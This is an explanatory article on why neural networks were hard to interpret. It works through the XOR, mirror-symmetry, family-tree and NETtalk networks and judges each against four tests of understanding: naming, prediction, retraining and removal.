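# Why neural networks were hard to interpret in the 1990s and 2000s: what could be understood in shallow networks and what could not

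## What a network with one hidden layer computes, and what it meant to understand one

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many copies of one simple element, called a unit or neuron. The connections between units have numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It starts from random values and adjusts them, example after example, until the network gives the right outputs. The trained network may pronounce words or recognise digits correctly even though nobody, including the people who trained it, can say how. Interpretability is the branch of research that tries to explain how such networks produce their outputs.

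The modern form of the problem dates from the mid-1980s. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described backpropagation, which passes the error at the output backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change. They also examined the small networks they had trained and explained how each one solved its task. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues call this work arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the procedure a network has learned. According to their history of the field, early networks were often small enough for a person to read directly, or became so once researchers had pruned them. As networks grew, the explanations stopped being readable. Knowing exactly what such a network computes helps explain why.

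### Units, weights and flat boundaries

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is called a sigmoid because its graph is S-shaped. Large negative sums give almost 0, a sum of zero gives 0.5, and large positive sums give almost 1. Increasing an input raises the unit's output if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The bias sets how easily the unit turns on. Some authors use a threshold instead, and a threshold of 1.5 is equivalent to a bias of −1.5.

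In a network with one hidden layer, the inputs feed a row of hidden units and the hidden units feed the output. "Hidden" means only that the training examples specify no values for these units. The examples fix what goes in and what should come out, and training settles the rest. With *m* hidden units and a single output *y*, the whole network is

hⱼ = σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), for j = 1, …, m

y = σ(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₘhₘ + c)

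Here x is the list of inputs, wⱼ · x is the sum of those inputs after each is multiplied by its weight in hidden unit j, and hⱼ is that unit's activation, the value it passes on. The output unit has its own weights v and bias c.

With two inputs, each pair of values is a point in a plane, and the points where wⱼ · x + bⱼ = 0 form a straight line. The hidden unit's activation is above 0.5 on one side of the line and below 0.5 on the other. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent. The ratios between the weights set the boundary's tilt, the bias shifts it, and the overall size of the weights and bias determines how abruptly the activation changes from 0 to 1.

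Each hidden unit only indicates which side of one flat boundary the input lies on, and its value changes gradually near that boundary. The output unit adds up the hidden units' values, each multiplied by its own weight, and this sum can produce a bent or broken boundary.

### Exclusive-or with two hidden units

The standard small example is exclusive-or. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. The four possible inputs form the corners of a square, and the two that require an output of 1 are at opposite corners. No straight line separates them from the other two, so no single unit can do the task. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed this limitation in 1969. Rumelhart and colleagues explained that a network without hidden units gives similar outputs to similar inputs, whereas exclusive-or requires the same output for the inputs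 that overlap least.

Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, gives a solution with two hidden units. His units use a step function instead of the sigmoid, so they output 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. One hidden unit has weights −1 and −1 and a bias of 1.5, so it computes NAND ("not both") and is on unless both inputs are 1. The other has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5, so it computes OR and is on if at least one input is 1. The output unit has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5, so it comes on only when both hidden units are on, which happens when exactly one input is 1.

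The plots below show the four inputs as the network receives them and then as the output unit receives them, with the two hidden activations as coordinates. X marks inputs that should give 1 and O marks inputs that should give 0.

```
  Before: the inputs                 After: the hidden activations

  y                                  OR unit
  1 |  X         O                   1 |  O    \    XX
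    |                                  |          \
    |                                  |             \
  0 |  O         X                   0 |            O
    +--------------- x                 +--------------- NAND unit
       0         1                        0         1
```

The hidden layer maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, the corner where both hidden units are on. A single straight line now separates them from the other inputs, and the output unit can draw one such line. For this reason, *Breaking Through*, a course chapter on multi-layer networks, describes the hidden layer as a change of coordinates.

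Bland's nine numbers barely work with the logistic function instead of the step. The output is 0.44 for the inputs that should give 1 and 0.42 for those that should give 0. Multiplying all nine numbers by ten makes the boundaries sharper without moving them, and the outputs become 0.99 and 0.01.

Training does not have to arrive at this particular solution. Rumelhart and colleagues first wired a version by hand, with one hidden unit plus direct connections from the inputs to the output. Its hidden unit came on when both inputs were on, and then suppressed the output. After 558 passes through the four examples, backpropagation produced roughly the reverse, a hidden unit that came on when *neither* input was on. Bland counted the possibilities for the design with two hidden units. If the units use step functions, each of the three can compute 14 functions of its two inputs, which makes 2,744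 combinations, and 16 of them compute exclusive-or. In one of these, one hidden unit detects "only the first input", the other detects "only the second", and the output unit computes OR.

Even this tiny network was hard to understand fully. Rumelhart's group reported that two training runs got stuck in what they took to be a local minimum, a setting of the weights that gives wrong answers but that no small change improves. Twelve years later, Bland argued that the network with two hidden units has sixteen minima and that all of them solve the problem.

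### Local and distributed representations

A few words are enough to describe what each hidden unit in the exclusive-or network does. Whether this is also true of a larger network depends on how its hidden layer represents information. In another 1986 chapter, *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart distinguished two kinds of representation. In a local representation each unit stands for one thing, whereas in a distributed representation a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

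Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network that is close to the smallest example of a distributed code. It has eight inputs, exactly one of which is on at a time, and it must reproduce the same pattern at eight outputs after passing it through three hidden units. The input is a local code, but three hidden units are too few for each input to have its own. After training, the third input produced the hidden activations 1, 1, 0 and the seventh produced 1, 0, 0.5. The first hidden unit was fully on for the third, fourth and seventh inputs and half on for the first and sixth. Those inputs have nothing in common that would give the unit a meaning, so one can only list the cases in which it comes on. Yet the three activations together identify the input uniquely.

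Hinton and colleagues used an example closer to a real task, a network that maps the spelling of a word to features of its meaning. In the local version, each unit in the middle layer responds to one word. In the distributed version, each middle unit responds to a set of words, such as all those with the same opening letters, and supports every feature of any word in that set. The word *cat* switches on several of these units. Each supports many irrelevant features, but only the features of *cat* receive support from all of them.

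This kind of code is efficient, for a counterintuitive reason. If each unit responds to a round zone in a space of possible features, the units together can locate a point more accurately when their zones are wide and overlapping than when they are small. The set of active units changes whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone, and wide zones put more edges in its path. With *n* units, zones of radius *r* and a space of *k* dimensions, accuracy grows in proportion to n·rᵏ⁻¹, so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the code 32 times more accurate. Hinton and colleagues add that this only works when few features are present at once, because many features together would activate too many units to tell apart. Widening the zones also makes each unit less specific, which makes it harder to understand the network one unit at a time.

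### One hidden layer is enough for almost anything

With a handful of hidden units the network draws simple boundaries. In 1989 mathematicians established what happens when the number of hidden units is free. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied sums of the form

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + αₘσ(wₘ · x + bₘ)

which is the network above without the final σ. Take any continuous function f, with each input between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε, however small. Cybenko proved that some sum of this form stays within ε of f at every point. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, reached the result by a different route and for any function that rises from 0 to 1, even one that rises in jumps. The result goes by the name of the universal approximation theorem.

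The case of a single input shows why the universal approximation theorem holds. A steep sigmoid is nearly a step, and its bias sets where the step falls. One step up and one step down make a block of any chosen width and height, and enough narrow blocks side by side can approximate any continuous curve. The proof for many inputs requires more mathematics.

The theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, but it gives no way to train one and no useful bound on its size. Cybenko strongly suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", meaning hidden units, and Hornik and colleagues also left open how many were needed.

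A network with one hidden layer is therefore not necessarily easy to interpret. For any continuous function, however complicated, some network with one hidden layer can approximate it as closely as desired, and a faithful description of that network has to be as complicated as the function. The proofs also do not require individual hidden units to represent anything meaningful. The networks of 1986 were understandable because they had few units and their tasks had simple solutions.

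Authors count layers differently, which can confuse readers of the original sources. The textbook *A Course in Machine Learning* states the theorem for "two-layer" networks, counting the hidden layer and the output, and Hornik and colleagues count the same way. Hinton and colleagues also count the input, so their spelling network has three layers. Rumelhart and colleagues use "two-layer" for a network with no hidden units at all. Counting only the hidden layers avoids this confusion. A shallow network then has one hidden layer, and a deep network has two or more.

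### Four tests of understanding

People who say that they understand a network can mean quite different things by it. Four tests pull these meanings apart:

- Naming: can a person say what a given unit does?
- Prediction: can someone who has only the explanation work out what the network will answer?
- Retraining: does the explanation still hold after training has started again from other random weights?
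- Removal: does taking out a part have the effect that the explanation predicts?

Bland's exclusive-or network easily passes the naming test because "not both" and "at least one" fully describe its hidden units. The eight-input network fails the test. NETtalk, a 1987 network that turned English spelling into speech sounds, also largely fails because most of its hidden units had several roles. Hinton and colleagues granted that a pattern is harder to name than a single unit. They also warned that a person who has set every connection by hand may only think they understand the resulting network if its behavior depends on interactions across the whole pattern.

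Prediction can be a less demanding test of understanding than it sounds, because an explanation can predict a network's outputs while describing only the task, or another machine that does the same task. For a network that computes exclusive-or, a list of the four inputs with their answers predicts the outputs perfectly but contains nothing about the hidden layer.

Whether an explanation still holds after retraining depends on how specific it is. Bland's sixteen combinations show that "one hidden unit computes NAND" is true of only some trained exclusive-or networks. But in every network of this design that solves the task, the hidden layer rearranges the four inputs so that one straight line separates them. This more general explanation is safer but less informative about any particular network.

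Removal is the only one of the four that interferes with the network. Mueller and colleagues define a general version, in which one runs the network normally, runs it again with one component forced to some other value, and compares the outputs. They also note that such interventions were not yet an established method when networks were small enough to read. The result depends on the forced value. Holding either Bland's OR unit or the NAND unit at 0 makes the output always 0, so the two removals look the same although the units do different jobs. Holding the OR unit at 1 instead gives a wrong output only for the input (0, 0), while holding the NAND unit at 1 gives a wrong output only for (1, 1).

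When a code is distributed, removing units can be informative even if no one can name what each unit represents. Deleting a unit from the spelling network should wipe out one word if each word has its own unit, but do slight damage to several words if the code is distributed. Hinton and colleagues tested this on a working version with 20 middle units and 20 words. Its units switched on and off at random, with probabilities controlled by the weights. The intact network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable and wiped out none. In 10,000 trials with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of a different word.

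## The symmetry and family tree networks of 1986: weights that could be read directly

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained two networks in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a four-page paper in *Nature*, and printed weights from both so that readers could work out what the hidden units did. The symmetry network decides whether a string of six digits reads the same in both directions. It has two hidden units, and the paper gives all its weights and biases. The family tree network, which answers questions about who is related to whom, has thirty hidden units in three layers, and the paper gives the weights into six of those units.

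### Mirror symmetry with two hidden units

Each digit of the string is 0 or 1. The network should output 1 for 110011, which is symmetrical, and 0 for 110010, which is not. Only eight of the 64 possible strings are symmetrical, because the first three digits of a symmetrical string determine the last three.

A network without hidden units cannot do this task, just as it cannot do exclusive-or. Rumelhart and colleagues explain that a single digit on its own gives no evidence of whether the string is symmetrical. Any given digit is 1 in four of the eight symmetrical strings and in 28 of the 56 others, which is half in both cases. A weighted sum of the digits therefore has the same average over the two groups, so it cannot be above a threshold for every symmetrical string and below it for every other string.

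Backpropagation found a solution with two hidden units after 1,425 passes through the 64 strings. The weights into one hidden unit, from the first digit to the last, were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The other hidden unit had almost exactly the same weights with the signs reversed. Two digits at mirrored positions have weights of the same size and opposite sign, so their contributions cancel out if the digits are equal. The three sizes are also in a ratio of about 4:1:2.

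Rounder numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. The network below is an illustration with the same structure as the trained one, but with the weights in order of size and simpler signs. The digits are b₁ to b₆, and S measures the imbalance between the two halves of the string:

S = b₁ + 2b₂ + 4b₃ − 4b₄ − 2b₅ − b₆

hidden unit A = σ(4S − 2)

hidden unit B = σ(−4S − 2)

output = σ(3 − 6A − 6B)

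For 110011, the imbalance is 1 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 0. Both hidden units receive only their bias of −2, so each has an activation of 0.12, and the output is 0.83. For 110010, the imbalance is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Unit A receives 4 − 2 = 2 and its activation rises to 0.88, which lowers the output to 0.09.

| String | Imbalance S | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110011 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
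| 110010 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 110001 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 010011 | −1 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

The ratio 1:2:4 gives each half-pattern its own sum. The first three digits contribute b₁ + 2b₂ + 4b₃, which is 0 for 000, 7 for 111, and a different whole number for each of the six patterns in between, as in binary notation with the digit nearest the middle worth the most. The network subtracts the same sum for the last three digits, read in reverse, so the imbalance is zero only when the two halves mirror each other. With three equal weights, 100010 would have an imbalance of 1 − 1 = 0, and the network would wrongly classify it as symmetrical. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 would cause the same error on 110100, since 1 + 2 = 3.

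The trained network's weights have mixed signs, but its eight half-patterns still all have different sums. Measured in units of the smallest weight, the sums run from −1 to 6 instead of 0 to 7.

The network needs two hidden units because a sigmoid only rises as its input rises, so a single unit cannot respond to departures from zero in both directions. When the imbalance is negative, as for 010011, unit A receives −6, which is lower than the −2 it receives for a symmetrical string. Unit A stays off, and without another hidden unit the output would stay on. Unit B has the opposite weights, so it turns on for these strings. Unit A's flat boundary is at S = ½ and unit B's is at S = −½. The two boundaries are parallel, and the symmetrical strings lie between them.

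In their longer chapter from the same year, Rumelhart and colleagues report that they tried strings of various lengths and were surprised to find that two hidden units were always enough. They describe the solution the network learned as "much more elegant" than any they had previously considered.

They had a similar experience with parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. In the idealised form of the solution that training found, one hidden unit comes on if at least one input is on, the next if at least two are, and so on. Their weights to the output alternate between +1 and −1, so the total is 0 for an even count and 1 for an odd one. A trained network with four inputs and four hidden units counted the zeros instead of the ones. The group had not thought of this method until they saw it in a trained network. They add that they often found neater solutions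 by training a network with more hidden units than it needed and noticing which ones it left unused.

### The symmetry network and the four tests

Each unit's role is easy to name here. In the illustrative network, unit A turns on when the sum for the first half is larger than the sum for the mirror image of the second half, unit B turns on when it is smaller, and the output turns on when neither is true. The same description fits the trained network, except that one of the three digits counts negatively towards the sum.

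Someone who knows only the imbalance rule can also predict the output for all 64 strings without running the network. The same rule can be used to predict the weights of networks that nobody has trained yet. With eight inputs, the weights should follow the ratio 1:2:4:8, and with twenty inputs, the largest weight has to be 512 times the smallest. In principle, the same two hidden units can handle strings of any length, but longer strings require weights of greater range and precision.

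We can also use the explanation to predict the effect of removing part of the network. Holding unit A at 0 should not affect the symmetrical strings, but should make the network accept every string with a positive imbalance. In the illustrative network, the output for each of these 28 strings rises to about 0.95. The network still rejects the other 28 asymmetrical strings because they switch on unit B. Removing the middle pair of digits from the input should make the network wrongly accept exactly the eight strings whose only mismatch is in that pair, and the arithmetic confirms this.

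Retraining the network does not always produce the same pattern of weights. The chapter describes a second solution, reached after 1,208 presentations of each string, whose weights have the same ratio. Two successes do not show how often training reaches this solution, and Rumelhart and colleagues give no success rate. A modern online replication, *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, trained the network from 30 random starting points. Twenty runs classified all 64 strings correctly, typically after about 1,230 passes, and 17 of those had the 1:2:4 pattern with opposite signs. The other three had somewhat different ratios. Other ratios can work because weights of 2, 3 and 4, for example, also give eight different sums.

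Ten runs never solved the task. Four stayed at 87.5% correct, the score for answering "not symmetrical" every time, and six got stuck between 90 and 94%. This fits a remark in the *Nature* paper that training gets stuck in poor local minima only when a network has just enough connections for its task. Adding a few connections usually lets training get around these minima. The smallest network that can do a task may therefore be the easiest to read but the hardest to train.

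The replication coded the digits as −1 and +1 and used a larger learning rate and larger starting weights, so its failure rate of one in three is not an estimate for 1986. The more reliable finding is that the pair of digits with the largest weight varies from run to run. It is the outermost pair in the *Nature* network and the innermost in the replication's main example. The middle digits therefore count most in only some trained networks, but in all of them mirrored digits cancel and each half has its own sum.

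### Two families and 104 facts

The family tree network had a less artificial task. Its data describe an English family and an Italian family of twelve people each. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, while Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria and James are married and have two children, Colin and Charlotte. Arthur is married to Margaret, and Jennifer to Charles. The Italian tree has the same shape, so each English person has an Italian counterpart.

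*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986), a conference paper, describes the experiment in more detail. Each fact consists of a person, a relationship and a second person. The twelve relationships are father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network receives the first person and the relationship and has to produce the second person. For "Colin, aunt" it should turn on two outputs, Jennifer and Margaret. The two trees contain 104 facts if multiple answers like these count as one fact.

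The signal passes through these layers:

```
  24 people          12 relationships      inputs, one unit each
      |                     |
   6 units               6 units           first hidden layer
       \                   /
         \               /
             12 units                      second hidden layer
                |
             6 units                       third hidden layer
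                |
            24 people                      outputs, one unit each
```

Hinton calls this a five-layer network, counting the input and output layers. Its three hidden layers make it deep, and *family_trees* (2023), the documentation of a teaching simulation, uses the task to illustrate learning in a deep network. The six units that receive the input for people are a deliberate bottleneck, like the three hidden units of the eight-input network, and they force the network to represent each person as a pattern.

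Each person has a separate input unit, so Colin's input is no more similar to his sister Charlotte's than to an Italian grandfather's. The network therefore has to learn anything it represents about age or family from the facts it is trained on.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 passes. By the end, the correct outputs were above 0.8 and all the others below 0.2 for every training fact. He then tested the network on the four remaining facts and repeated the procedure from new random weights. An answer counted as right if the correct output was above 0.5 and all the others were below. The network got all four facts right in one run and three in the other. The *Nature* paper mentions only the perfect score.

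Eight test answers are very few, but they were hard to get right because the input person had never appeared with the correct answer during training and had often appeared with other answers. A method that only learned which inputs go with which outputs would have learned to avoid the right person. Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012), in *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, nevertheless judged the four test facts unsuitable and pointed out that Hinton had no control condition to show that the network carried over knowledge from one family to the other. Their own experiment addressed both problems, and they concluded that it supports Hinton's interpretation more strongly than the original did.

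### Weights drawn as squares

To find out what the six person units represented, Hinton drew their weights. Each unit has a panel with 24 squares, one for each person. White squares are positive weights, black squares are negative weights, and a square's area shows the size of the weight. The twelve English people are in the upper row, and each Italian is directly below his or her English counterpart.

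These drawings are now known as Hinton diagrams. *Why Hinton Diagrams?*, a guide to a software package that draws them, explains that they are appealing because large weights stand out, weights near zero almost disappear, and black and white are enough to show the sign. In the family tree diagram, the order of the people matters as much as the squares. A unit that separates the nationalities has one colour along the upper row and the other along the lower, while the two rows match if a unit ignores nationality.

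Unit 1 mainly represented nationality, which most of the other units did not encode. Unit 2 represented generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation. Unit 6 represented a person's branch of the family. None of these features appears in the inputs or outputs, and nobody had specified that generation is a useful feature with three values.

Because most units don't encode nationality, an English person and their Italian counterpart have very similar patterns. Learning about Colin's relatives therefore also affects the network's answers about Alfonso, the corresponding Italian boy. In all four test cases, the network slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, an error one would expect when two patterns differ mainly in one unit.

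Hinton also noticed that none of the six person units represented sex, which surprised him at first. He explained that each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person is redundant. For example, Colin's aunt and Charlotte's aunt are both women. One of the six relationship units was devoted entirely to the sex of the second person, who is the answer. Hinton expected that adding a word such as "spouse", which leaves the sex of the answer open, would make the network represent the sex of the first person as well. Retraining the network with such a word would test this, but he did not report doing so.

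The diagram is so informative partly because exactly one of the 24 person inputs is on at a time. A person unit's activation is therefore σ(w + b), where w is the weight from that person and b is the bias, so the 24 squares are a complete table of the unit's responses, apart from the bias. In the symmetry network, several inputs can be on together, so understanding any of the weights requires thinking about sums.

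To make the weights easier to read, Hinton also shrank each one by 0.2% after every update, a procedure called weight decay. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error shrinks towards zero, while a useful one settles where the correction from the error balances the decay, so its final size shows how useful it is. The network ran for 1,500 passes with weight decay, but without it reached a negligible error after 573.

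Weight decay sometimes leads a network to split one function between two units with nearly identical weights. This happens because weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and two weights of size w/2 add only half as much to that penalty as one weight of size w. Someone who assumes that each unit has its own function would then count one feature as two.

### How much of the family tree network anyone read

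In 1986, Hinton named three of the six person units and singled out one of the six relationship units, the one that represented sex. The published diagrams show the weights into all twelve units. If every layer connects fully to the next, the diagrams cover 216 of the network's 576 connections.

Neither paper has such a diagram for the second and third hidden layers. Both show the activations of every unit for a single question, about Colin's aunts, but neither names any of the 18 units in these layers or gives their weights.

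Hinton did offer an account of how such layers could work, in which the basic step is what he called a micro-inference. For example, a unit in the middle of a network might come on when the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, as "husband" does in these very conventional families. That unit can then activate the feature "old" in the representation of the answer. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989), a survey of learning methods, gives two more examples: the father of an Italian is Italian, and the father of a middle-aged person is old. A fairly small number of these steps would capture much of the information in the trees. The account is plausible, and the first hidden layer has the kind of features it requires, but Hinton did not show that any of the twelve units in the second hidden layer performs a micro-inference.

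Hinton acknowledged that such an account would differ from an ordinary explanation. He compared micro-inferences to scientific laws, and the hidden features to the terms in which scientists state them. But he added that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made up of a very large number of statistical laws, especially if they needed a heavy computation to work out what the laws predicted.

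The names given to units in the first hidden layer are also less exact than they seem. The 1986 papers call the feature in unit 2 "generation", while the text of the 1989 survey calls it "age". The oldest generation in these two families is always the oldest group of people, so the data fit both names equally well. The survey also gives unit 4 instead of unit 6 as the unit for the branch of the family, which may be a slip or a change of numbering. Hinton had a more careful way to describe a unit, which was to list the people for whom it is active. That list is certain, whereas saying that the unit's activity means "old" is an interpretation.

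Whether these units count as local or distributed also depends on the language used to describe the network, as Hinton points out in his 1989 survey. The first hidden layer is distributed when described in terms of people, since Colin is a pattern over six units, but largely local when described in terms of nationality and generation, which have one unit each. Hinton could read the layer because he had found terms like these that fitted individual units.

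Changing a network's design can make its hidden units harder to describe in words. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, trained a network with a single hidden layer of six units on 312 facts about six families of the same shape. Its units respond most strongly to a middle range of input, instead of responding more as the input increases, and its inputs already encode each person's family, sex and generation. Piercey and Dawson plotted each hidden unit's activation for all 312 facts, found that the activations fell into separate bands, and looked for what the facts in each band had in common.

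Two of the six hidden units were easy to name because their bands corresponded to families. The other four had no simple name, even though the task was nearly the same as Hinton's and the network had fewer layers. A typical band in these four units contained the sons of one person together with the aunts and uncles of another, and one unit had a band of 240 facts with no definite common feature. To identify the answer to "who is Victoria's father?", the network had to combine the bands of all four units.

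Hinton did not try the removal test on his network. His reading implies that without unit 1, the network should confuse people with their counterparts in the other family but still get the generation and the branch right. If it failed in some other way, the name "nationality" would be incomplete.

### The claim to be the first mechanistic study

Mueller and colleagues call the 1986 work arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study because, in their account, Rumelhart's group inspected each activation and weight, labelled the rule each one encoded, and checked whether the learned procedure matched human intuition about the task.

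This describes the work on the symmetry network well. The network has only 17 weights and biases, and the explanation accounts for all of them. The one exception is that the solution did not match the researchers' intuition. They learned a new method from the network, which is a stronger result than confirming one they already had in mind.

The claim goes too far as a description of the work on the family tree network. The group explained some units in the first hidden layer and none in later layers. They had good evidence for what the network represents about a person, but only a hypothesis about how it gets from there to an answer. Much of what people now call mechanistic interpretability is about that step.

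Neither study used interventions, which many researchers now expect from a mechanistic explanation. This hardly matters for the symmetry network, because anyone can use the printed weights to calculate the effect of removing a unit. The lack of interventions matters more for the family tree network, because the names given to its units are based on how the weights look.

Size explains part of the difference between the two networks, but not why Hinton could read the first hidden layer of the family tree network and stopped there, since the third hidden layer also has only six units. The person units in the first hidden layer receive input from units that each stand for a named person, so we know what the input end of each weight represents. A weight into the second hidden layer comes from another hidden unit, so its meaning depends on what that unit represents.

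Hinton also knew what structure to look for. He had drawn the trees himself, so he could arrange the squares by nationality and position in the tree, and he could notice that sex was missing because he expected to find it. The task can also be described by short logical rules. Quinlan's program FOIL, which learns explicit logical rules from examples, got 78 of 80 test facts right over twenty repetitions of the experiment, according to the notes to Hinton's *Kinship* data set (1986).

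The researchers knew which strings were symmetrical, but they did not already know the symmetry network's method of detecting them. They could be sure of their explanation because they could check it against all 64 inputs. For the family tree network, they had the expected features to guide them, but only four unseen facts on which to test each run.

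## NETtalk, 1987: patterns across units could be read, most single units could not

NETtalk, a network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds, had about a thousand times as many weights and biases as the symmetry network. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) could interpret only a few of its 80 hidden units individually, but they could make sense of patterns of activity across the whole hidden layer.

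### Seven letters in, one sound out

In English, the sound of a letter depends on its neighbours and often on the particular word. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". NETtalk therefore receives seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. A word moves through this window letter by letter, so each letter is in the middle once.

Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. Exactly one of the 29 is on. The seven positions make 203 inputs, which feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 outputs. Twenty-one of the outputs describe how the mouth makes the sound, so "b" switches on the units for "voiced", "labial" (made with the lips) and "stop". The other five mark stress and syllable boundaries. The program compares the 26 output values with the code of every phoneme, or elementary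 speech sound, and picks the closest. The network has 18,320 connections between layers and one threshold for each of its 309 units, for a total of 18,629 adjustable numbers.

The network had to give one output per letter, but "phone" has five letters and only three sounds. The designers solved this by hand, matching the "f" sound to the letter "p" and giving the "h" and the final "e" a symbol for silence. According to *NetTalk Corpus*, the notes to the published data set, creating and testing the dictionary took about 250 hours of work.

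A network with no hidden units got 82% of the phonemes right on the 1,000 most common English words, and one with 120 hidden units got 98%. Without further training, the larger network got 77% right on a dictionary of 20,012 words, and it reached 90% after five training passes through the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg analyzed a network with 80 hidden units that had reached 95% on the 1,000 words.

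They argued that even their largest network was too small to have memorised the dictionary. Random changes of up to 0.5 in every weight had little effect, so they estimated that each weight needs only about 4 bits of precision. At that precision, the 80-unit network holds about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary takes nearly 2,000,000. This argument is weaker for the network they analysed, because its 1,000 training words would take only about 100,000 bits at the dictionary's average per word. The 77% score is better evidence that training had found regularities, since about 19 in 20 of the dictionary's words were new to the network.

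### Eighty activations for every letter

A hidden unit in NETtalk adds up the weights of seven letters at once, whereas the person units of the family tree network have only one active input at a time. There are about 17 billion possible seven-letter windows, most of them not English, so no drawing of the weights could show the unit's response to each one.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore recorded the units' activations on real words. For each letter of each word, they drew the 80 activations as squares, much as in a Hinton diagram. On average, about 20% of the units (16 of the 80) were highly active for a given input, and most of the others were nearly off. This falls between two extremes that their chapter in *Perspectives in Memory Research* (1988) describes. One is a purely local code, known as the "grandmother cell" hypothesis, and the other is a "holographic" code, in which a large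 share of the neurons in an area helps represent each item.

Many units were highly active only for certain letters, sounds or pairings of the two. One unit responded only to vowels, but such clear cases were rare, and most units were involved in more than one regularity. (Decades later, the superposition hypothesis offered a reason why trained units might have several roles.) Because the 80 units could not each be labeled with a single role, Sejnowski and Rosenberg asked instead whether their activations together had an orderly structure.

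### From activations to a tree

Sejnowski and Rosenberg first sorted the inputs into 79 letter-to-sound correspondences. The "c" in "cat" is one correspondence, and the "c" in "city" is another. For each correspondence, they averaged each hidden unit's activation over every occurrence in the training words. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers, one per hidden unit.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then used hierarchical clustering to arrange these vectors in a tree. The procedure joins the two closest vectors into a group, then keeps joining the closest remaining pair of vectors or groups until everything is in one group. They measured straight-line distance in the 80-dimensional space. They defined the distance between two groups as the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other, a rule called complete linkage.

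An invented example with two hidden units shows how this works, and why two networks can give the same tree although their units behave differently:

| Letter and sound | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "a" in "cat" | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| "e" in "bed" | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| "t" in "ten" | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9 |

In Network 1 the two vowels are 0.22 apart, while "t" is 0.81 from "a" and 0.71 from "e". The procedure therefore joins the vowels first and adds "t" at a distance of 0.81. Network 2 has the same three distances, so it produces the same tree. But the first unit of Network 1 comes on for vowels, while Network 2 has no such unit and its second unit comes on for the consonant.

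The tree for NETtalk had two main branches, one for vowels and one for consonants. Within the vowel branch, the correspondences grouped mainly by letter, so that different pronunciations of "a" were near one another. The consonants followed a mixed scheme that depended more on similarity of sound.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were "completely different", but the three trees had the same hierarchy, with some differences in detail. Part of the difference in the weights may come from the order of the hidden units, because swapping two units changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes. Order cannot explain all of it, because each unit would then have had a counterpart in the other networks, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find units with the same function in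 different networks.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the stable properties of a network are in groups of units, not in single units or connections, and suggested that the same may be true of the cerebral cortex. Three networks with the same design and training words are a small sample for such a general claim. They also compared the networks' trees by eye and gave no numerical measure of how similar two trees were.

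Of the four tests, the tree passes the one for retraining, which a description of a single NETtalk unit fails. The tree is much less useful for prediction, because someone who has only the tree knows that the network codes vowels and consonants differently but cannot work out how it will pronounce a new word. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also did not test the tree by removal. They damaged the network by changing all its weights at random, and performance declined gradually. This supports the view that the code is distributed, but it does not show what any individual unit, such as the vowel unit, contributes.

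### How much of the tree came from the designers and from English

The most striking feature of the tree, the split between vowels and consonants, was already present in the output code. The codes for all vowels, but almost no consonants, include a unit for tongue height. The five stress units are also used differently for vowels and consonants. The network had to distinguish vowels from consonants to get its outputs right, so it is unsurprising that the hidden layer did too.

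Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removed this influence by giving each phoneme its own output unit, as the computer scientist Jerome Feldman had suggested. This made all phonemes equally different from one another at the output. He trained this version, again with 80 hidden units, on about 16,000 words, and it got 90% of the phonemes right on 1,000 new words. He then averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 phonemes and clustered the averages.

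In his account of the tree, the vowels and consonants separated again, with only two consonants, the sounds of "wh" in "what" and "y" in "yes", on the wrong side or in doubt.

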